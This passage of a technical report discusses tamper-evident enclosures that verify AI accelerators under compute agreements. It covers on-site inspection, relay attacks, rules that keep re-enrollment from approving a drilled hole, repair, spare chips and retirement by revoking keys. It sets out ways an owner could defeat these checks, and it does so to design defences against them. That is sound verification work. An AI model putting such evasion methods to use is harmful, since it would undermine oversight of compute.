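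Immler and colleagues have proposed, but not built, a foil that produces responses to challenges. For each challenge, the circuit would combine different pieces of the cover and measure the result. Replaying a simple recording would not work against this design, but capacitances connected in parallel add up, so an owner who had measured every piece could probably calculate the responses.

An inspector on site has evidence that does not depend on the measuring chip:

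- **The resin.** Immler and colleagues expect a visual check to reveal replaced resin because its mix of particles would look different. The inspector could compare it with photographs from enrollment.
- **An X-ray image.** An inspector could use an X-ray system like the one in the 2019 tests to look for holes and repair wires without any help from the device.
- **A deliberate disturbance.** The inspector could warm one corner of the enclosure and see whether the readings from that corner respond. A fake would need its own temperature sensors and a good model of the foil.

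The inspector also has to know which module is responding. An opened module could forward the random number to an intact module elsewhere and return the intact module's signature. Disconnecting the module from the network prevents this. A remote inspector could only measure the response delay, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that private or satellite links can make a distant chip respond faster than the inspector expects.

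### Enrolling again without approving a hole

Immler and colleagues suggest re-enrolling the device in the field if aging becomes a problem. The device measures the foil again and stores new helper data. Garb and colleagues chose a scheme that makes this easy because it derives the key from a random number, so a new enrollment can produce a new key.

For an attacker, re-enrollment is a way to make damage permanent. Someone who drills a hole and then triggers a new enrollment gets a module that treats the hole as part of its fingerprint. The following rules would limit this:

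1. The module must rebuild its old key before it may enroll again. This excludes a hole that has already destroyed the key, but it also means that owners must re-enroll before drift becomes too large.
2. The total change since the first enrollment must stay below a fixed limit. Without such a limit, an attacker could damage the foil in small steps. If each enrollment accepted a shift of 250 points, two would be enough to approve the 500-point shift typical of a hole, and ten would approve 2,500 points.
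3. The pattern must look like aging. Heat and moisture affect nodes across the whole foil, whereas a hole mainly affects the electrodes it cuts. Immler and colleagues found that the absolute capacitances can even show roughly where a hole is.
4. Outsiders must approve the new record. Petrie and Aarne propose that a guarantee processor accept updates only if enough of the designated parties have authorized them, and the same rule could apply to helper data.
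5. Each record must carry a number, and the module must reject any number lower than the latest. Otherwise, an owner could restore an old record whose signature is still valid.

The second and third rules require someone to keep the original readings. The module could store them encrypted with its own key and compare new readings with them itself, but the outsiders would then have to trust the measuring chip again. The outsiders could instead use the rounded absolute values for an independent check, which would catch large damage but not a slow drift of a few femtofarads.

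A module that can no longer rebuild its key cannot show that age was the cause. It would have to go to an inspector or repair center, even if its owner had done nothing wrong.

### Repair and retirement

Immler and colleagues did not design their enclosure to be serviced, even by its owner. If a voltage regulator inside it failed, a repair center would have to cut the enclosure open, which would destroy the key and everything encrypted with it. The center would then fit a new foil, and the enroller would have to repeat the checks made before the first sealing, because a corrupt repair center could add a wiretap as easily as a corrupt board assembler could.

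Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to reopen an enclosure, and suggest including spare accelerators, much as solid-state drives include spare memory. The number of spares needed depends on how often the hardware fails. If 5 percent of accelerators failed each year (an invented figure), 23 percent would have failed after five years. Over that time, a sealed tray of four would have a 64 percent chance of at least one failure, and a sealed rack would need to start with about 93 accelerators to have an average of 72 still working at the end. Petrie and Aarne add that spares are easier to use in Nvidia's rack, where central switches connect the accelerators, than in Google's grid of chips, where one failure disrupts the routing.

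Putting each accelerator in its own enclosure wastes less hardware when something fails, but it gives the operator many more fingerprints to enroll and check. Repairs also give an owner a good way to hide tampering, so a verifier should compare each owner's repair rate with the rates of others using the same hardware model.

Chips also leave frontier AI work because newer ones replace them. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that an old generation of accelerators stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches. Retired chips can still compute, but attackers can also buy cheap second-hand modules to practice on. O'Gara and colleagues point to 2023 reports of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centers, so reworking hardware at scale is already an established business.

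To retire a module, the verifier should add its public key to a list of withdrawn keys, so that other chips and inspectors reject its signatures. Deleting the helper data is not a reliable alternative, because the data is not secret and anyone who kept a copy could put it back and recover the key from the intact foil. If an agreement limits total computing power, someone also has to watch the chip being destroyed, because an owner could report a module as scrapped and open it afterwards.
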